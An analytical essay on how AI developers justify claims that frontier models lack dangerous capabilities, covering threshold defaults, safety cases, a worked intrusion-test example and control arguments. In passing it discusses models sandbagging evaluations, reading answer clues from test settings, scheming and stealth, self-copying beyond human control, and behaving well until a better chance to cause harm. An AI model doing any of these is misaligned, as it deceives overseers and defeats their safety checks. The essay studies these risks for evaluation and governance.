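Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as outside testers. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had ten business days of API access for its capability tests and ran five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for such tests.

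Anthropic describes the outside findings as consistent with its own. METR was not paid for the work. It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. But METR states that it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Its work is evidence about whether AI is dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but does not establish whether the pace has risen by a factor of 1.5 or 2.1.

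### Absent until shown, or present until ruled out

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has reached a threshold, so a developer needs a default rule. The developer can treat the capability as absent until tests show it, or as present until tests rule it out.

Team B succeeded in three of 100 attempts, which puts the true success rate above about 0.8% and below about 7.6%, with 95% confidence in each bound. If the threshold were 5%, this result would not establish whether the model reaches it. A developer that treats the capability as absent until shown would then release the model without further safeguards, while one that treats it as present until ruled out would add them.

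The default also affects how thoroughly a developer tests. A developer that can treat a capability as absent until shown benefits from weak tests, and Team A's ten failed runs would be enough to clear a model. If the developer must instead treat the capability as present until ruled out, it has to pay for safeguards when its tests are too weak to rule the capability out. This gives it a reason to run more trials, but also a reason to elicit the capability poorly, because a poorly elicited model is easier to clear.

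After success rates on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, OpenAI adopted the cautious default for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* says the company would plan as though each new model could reach High. Anthropic did much the same in biology. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out the relevant uplift, according to an outside summary of the model's *System card* (2025).

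These precautionary designations commit a company to safeguards but not to the claim that the model is dangerous, so they should not be counted as evidence that it is. When OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to classifying Astra as Critical, it changed its claim about the model, but many of the practical measures had already started with the weaker statement.

Developers are inconsistent about whether they treat a capability as absent until it is shown. For Astra, OpenAI acted on the possibility of a Critical cyber capability before the model had shown one. In biology, OpenAI judged the model to be below Critical because it fell short on four tests, although the same system card describes the test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic reports that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. With that wording, Anthropic treats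 the capability as absent until shown, and the statement's value as evidence depends on how thoroughly the company looked.

The cautious default has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense. At the Critical level, the default could halt development. Developers could never release anything if they had to prove the absence of every imaginable danger.

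The cautious default makes sense where there is already some sign of danger and a mistake would be hard to reverse. Matching experts on most tests of laboratory knowledge is one such sign, and GPT-2 showed none. The developer should state the default before testing so that it can't choose one to suit the results.

### Committing in advance or judging later

Critics argue that a developer can shift a vague threshold when a model approaches it. If a company promises to respond to "meaningful" assistance but also decides what is meaningful, no outsider can show that it broke the promise. Competition to release models also gives the company a reason to decide that its latest model falls below the threshold.

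Companies can also change which harms have a threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the subject through other policies. Signatories of the EU Code still have to assess harmful manipulation, so a company can remain legally required to assess a harm after dropping its own voluntary commitment.

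The measures required after a model reaches a threshold can be just as vague. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's standard for High safeguards for not making clear how much assurance is enough. A correct decision also doesn't prove that the process behind it is reliable. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but argued that the company's process for making such decisions was breaking down.

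Developers can answer that fixed numbers go out of date, and that a company permanently bound to old tests would end up measuring the wrong thing. Astra's results support this. OpenAI thinks two of its four High tests in biology may no longer distinguish between strong models, and it replaced ExploitBench because of possible contamination. It also retired an older design test after finding that some versions of the model could read a clue to the answer in the name of a software setting.

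A fixed danger threshold also gives a developer a reason to train a model to score lower, the opposite of the incentive with ordinary benchmarks. Refusal training can lower the score without removing any skill. Astra's raw score on the tacit-knowledge test was 63.3%, below the 80% cut-off. If the rule had been to compare raw scores with 80%, OpenAI could have stayed under the threshold by teaching the model to decline the questions.

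This is a good reason not to rely on one permanent number, but it doesn't justify leaving the whole decision until the results are in. OpenAI avoided the problem with refusals by using a scoring rule it had already applied to earlier models. A developer can set that rule in advance, along with the actor, the baseline, the success rate and the default for unclear cases, and none of these becomes obsolete when a model saturates a test. It can then replace the tests as models saturate them, provided it publishes results from the old and new versions side by side for at least one model. OpenAI partly did this when it reported results from its retired biology tests a final time.

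A numerical cut-off can also determine who has to explain a decision. If a model exceeds a published cut-off, the developer could be required to treat it as having reached the threshold unless the developer publishes its reasons for thinking otherwise and an outside expert examines them. This would still allow experts to overrule a bad test. The EU's computing threshold works similarly, with the Commission judging the developer's arguments.

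## From test results to a justified claim of inability

A developer that has set its thresholds and run its tests still has to explain why the results support its conclusion. In several other dangerous industries, companies do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

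Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the setting, the objectives set the acceptable risk, and the arguments and evidence connect the two. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the arguments persuade them otherwise. Listing the good practices a developer followed isn't enough, because a developer can follow them all and still release a dangerous system.

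### The premises of an inability argument

*Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, compares a dangerous model to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is a baby. For an AI model, the argument has six premises:

1. A red team has listed ways in which users or the model could cause the harm if nobody restricted the model.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out any of them.
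3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
5. The model will remain incapable throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding ways to cause harm, compared with the likely attackers and with the model itself.

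A thousand failed runs support only the third premise, so the developer needs separate evidence for the other five. Even if the developer were 95% sure of each premise, it would be only about 74% sure that all six were true, assuming the doubts were independent.

The sixth premise is especially hard to defend. Clymer and colleagues expect red teams to miss some threats and to fall short of the best possible scaffold. They want the developer either to leave a safety margin or to watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if necessary.

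### A template for cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) develop such an argument about hacking. They break the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims until test results can support each one. At every step they look for defeaters, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

The developer first separates conventional attacks from new kinds that nobody has seen. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests the model on the least demanding ones at a minimum. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. One such claim of inability is that the model can't help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

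The developer then chooses proxy tasks, in this case one set of puzzles about finding flaws and another about exploiting them. To set the pass marks, it needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search. Finally, it tests the model alone, with human oversight or in an uplift study. It then argues that the testers made no serious mistakes and drew out enough of the model's ability.

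| Step | What could defeat it |
|---|---|
| From the overall claim to threat models | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| From threat models to proxy tasks | The developer may pick tasks the model does badly; combined scores may hide how skills work together |
| From proxy tasks to results | Attackers may have unpublished scaffolds or better training data; the model may sandbag |

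Goemans and colleagues suggest working with governments on secret methods, asking outsiders to check the choice of tasks, and setting cautious pass marks in case better elicitation would raise scores. In 2024 they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but experimenters have since observed it, so a developer now needs evidence that its model is not sandbagging.

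Comparing levels of attacker can also miss an increase in the scale of attacks. A model that lets one apprentice attack 1,000 companies at once may not raise anyone's skill level, but it could lead to far more damage. Goemans and colleagues list attacks of greater scale or frequency as a problem for later work.

Evaluators can't test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined. For these, the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. Feakins and colleagues object that the template offers evidence for its claim about new attacks without arguing how that evidence supports the claim. They are right, because a monitoring plan describes how the developer would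 respond to a new attack but doesn't show that the model can't carry one out.

Feakins and colleagues also think AI developers rely too much on tests of the finished model. The case that an aircraft is safe rests on engineers' careful decisions throughout its design as well as on test flights. AI developers could use more evidence from the development process, such as records of which hazardous documents they kept out of the training data. But they don't design a model's abilities one by one, so tests will probably always matter more for AI than for aircraft.

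### Safety cases in practice

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies. The usual safety case made a conditional claim and supported it with test results. Many did not state what would count as acceptable, or how independent, recent and repeatable the evidence was. At most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues propose a template that requires the developer to state any comparison or threshold it uses, the standards for its evidence and the events that would trigger a new assessment.

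*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six outsiders, who spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model wasn't reliably stealthy on the company's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that matters in deployment.

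The reviewers also objected to Clymer's second premise, that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. A model could fail every test of stealth and still cause severe harm by another route.

Reviewers disagree about how to treat unanswered defeaters. The team that examined Google DeepMind's case holds that a developer can't accept the remaining risk while its safety case has unmitigated defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case that leaves several open, among them the possibility that an AI acts faster than its overseers can respond, but it doesn't take an open defeater as evidence that the case will fail. That seems reasonable only if the developer has estimated how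 much harm the defeater could allow, and the paper's own table rates the unanswered problem of speed "high".

Developers and testers more often publish a shorter judgement. In its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI concluded that the model was below its High level for cybersecurity but expected later models to reach that level soon. METR judged that further development of the model would pose little risk from automated AI research or from a model copying itself beyond human control. It based this on an aggressive six-month extrapolation and warned that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend.

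METR had estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an upper limit of 5 hours 50 minutes. If horizons doubled every four months, that upper limit would grow to about 16.5 hours over the six months. The judgement therefore depends on whether a model with a 16.5-hour horizon would still be safe, as well as on the model METR tested.

### How the safety margin shrinks

Suppose Team B repeats its intrusion test on 500 variants of the practice network, each with different software and flaws. The model gets one attempt at each and takes the protected file 15 times. Its success rate is again 3%, but the larger sample lowers the upper 95% bound to about 4.6%.

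The developer is worried about a lone programmer whose first failure would expose him. It will accept a 10% chance that his single attempt succeeds, so 10% is the dangerous level. Team B makes two allowances:

- The programmer might have a better prompt or scaffold than the testers, which could multiply the success rate by 1.5.
- Public scaffolds will improve, which could multiply it by another 1.4 every six months.

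After t months, the rate to compare with 10% is therefore

4.6% × 1.5 × 1.4^(t/6).

| Months until the next test | Rate the programmer might reach | Margin left (percentage points) | Highest upper bound that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 3.1 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 1.8 | 5.6% |
| 6 | 9.7% | 0.3 | 4.8% |
| 9 | 11.4% | None | 4.0% |
| 12 | 13.5% | None | 3.4% |

The result remains valid for six months but not for nine. Team B's original 100 attempts would not have supported the claim even on the first day, because their upper bound of 7.6% rises to 11.4% after the allowance for weak elicitation. Running more trials can therefore keep a result valid for longer.

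A developer that wants one test to cover later versions of a model needs a bigger margin. If new versions could double the success rate in six months, the highest passing bound would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%. Google DeepMind similarly assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level too. The outside reviewers wanted the safety case to describe what behaviour would invalidate it, because the company is deliberately improving some of the abilities it argues are missing.

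The allowances are guesses, and the 95% confidence doesn't cover them. Developers can base the allowances on past improvements, but a sudden advance like Project Naptime's would use up the whole margin.

### When to test again

Early policies called for tests at fixed intervals. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing. It also called for tests every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

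Current rules give more weight to events. Signatories of the EU Code run full assessments before release and when specified conditions arise. They also run lighter tests at trigger points, which may be dates, amounts of training or changes in the tools a model can use. METR (2025) has turned these requirements into a template for companies, with defined triggers and safety margins. The Code also requires a company to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed.

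The Code's fourth commitment also requires signatories to specify what risk they will accept and to use that to decide whether to proceed. Neither the Code nor California's reporting rule sets the size of the margin, so a developer can meet every deadline while relying on a result it should already have stopped using.

Buhl and colleagues show how a developer could build the margin into the safety case itself. Their example allows for one year of improvements to scaffolds and prompts, plus further training that uses about 10% of the original training compute. Once either limit is reached, the developer has to prepare a new case.

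### The completed intrusion claim

Team B can now fill in all seven elements.

| Element | Team B's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.1, tested as a helpful-only version; the weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Task and success criterion | Take the file from the best-protected machine, whether or not an alarm sounds; 500 variants of the network, one attempt at each |
| Success rate and confidence | Dangerous level 10%; 15 successes, so an upper bound of 4.6% at 95% confidence |
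| Elicitation and fine-tuning | Command line, scanner, the better of two scaffolds, up to 50 million tokens per attempt; fine-tuning on 100 worked intrusions into other networks |
| Actor and resources | A lone programmer with an ordinary account and one attempt, who leaves the model to work by itself |
| Counterfactual baseline | Free software takes the file in 3% of attempts |
| Period of validity | Six months, ending early if the developer changes the model or releases the weights, or if a public scaffold more than doubles the success rate |

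The claim is that, for the next six months, version 4.1 will give this programmer less than a 10% chance of taking the file from a network of this kind. To extend the claim to real companies, the developer must also show that the companies' networks are at least as hard to break into as the practice networks. The practice networks have no defenders, which helps the developer's case because defenders would make the task harder.

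The next table changes one element at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Does the claim survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases version 4.2 | No | Team B has not tested it |
| A success must not set off an alarm | Yes | The stricter rule can only remove some of the 15 successes |
| Reaching any inner machine counts as a success | Not without rescoring | Some of the 485 failures may have got that far |
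| The developer wants 99% confidence | No | The upper bound rises to about 5.3%, or 11% with the allowances |
| A new public scaffold triples the success rate | No | The bound becomes 13.8%, beyond what the allowances cover |
| The programmer gets five independent attempts | No | The dangerous level falls to 2.1% per attempt, below the 3% that Team B observed |
| An expert guides the model | Unknown | Team B measured the model working alone |
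| The free software stops working | Yes | The claim limits the programmer's total chance of success, though the model now adds more to it |
| The next test is in three months | Yes | The programmer might reach 8.2% |
| The next test is in a year | No | He might reach 13.5% |

A "no" means the developer can no longer justify its claim of inability, even though the model may not have become dangerous. For example, version 4.2 might be worse at hacking than version 4.1, but nobody will know until Team B tests it.

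### Threats that nobody listed

The main objection to all such arguments is that they cover only the threats and conditions someone thought to include. Team B considered a programmer who breaks in from outside, but not two models working together or an employee who already has a password. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risk. Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

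Clymer and colleagues propose that an outside team write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Having outsiders argue against a safety case seems worthwhile, whatever the exercise is called, because the outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's argument found routes to harm that it had left out, although they couldn't show that their own list was complete.

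The objection defeats any claim that a model is safe in every circumstance, but a developer rarely has to decide whether such a claim is true. It may instead need to decide whether to offer version 4.1 to customers for six months, while it monitors their use and can withdraw the model. The developer can justify that decision with an incomplete argument if the argument covers the most likely attackers, the developer states what it leaves out, and there is time to correct a mistake.

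This reply is weaker when the harm would be enormous or the decision irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. Monitoring won't help if the first sign of a missed threat is an epidemic. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case argue that for high-stakes decisions, behavioural tests alone can't give enough assurance, however many the developer runs.

### When a model is no longer incapable

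Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve. They think a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. A developer then has to argue for safety in another way.

In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards stop people from using the ability. The argument has much the same form as the previous one, but the red team must now get past the filters and monitoring as well as complete the task. All of Team B's elements still apply, and the developer must also show that the weights are secure.

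In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer claims that the model won't cause the harm even though it could. Refusals count as evidence here, but only if they withstand jailbreaks. The developer also has to show that the model will behave as well in use as it did in tests, including on rare inputs that no tester tried, and that it isn't just behaving well until it gets a better opportunity to cause harm.

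Lee and colleagues classify trained-in refusals as an intrinsic limit on a model's capability, and refusals produced by an outside filter as a form of control. When assessing misuse, it is safer to treat trained-in refusals as evidence of trustworthiness rather than inability, because they show only how the model tends to behave.

*Deference.* If models become too complex for people to assess, the developer might rely on an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. The developer would first have to show that the adviser is honest and at least as reliable as human experts. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought existing systems fell far short of that.
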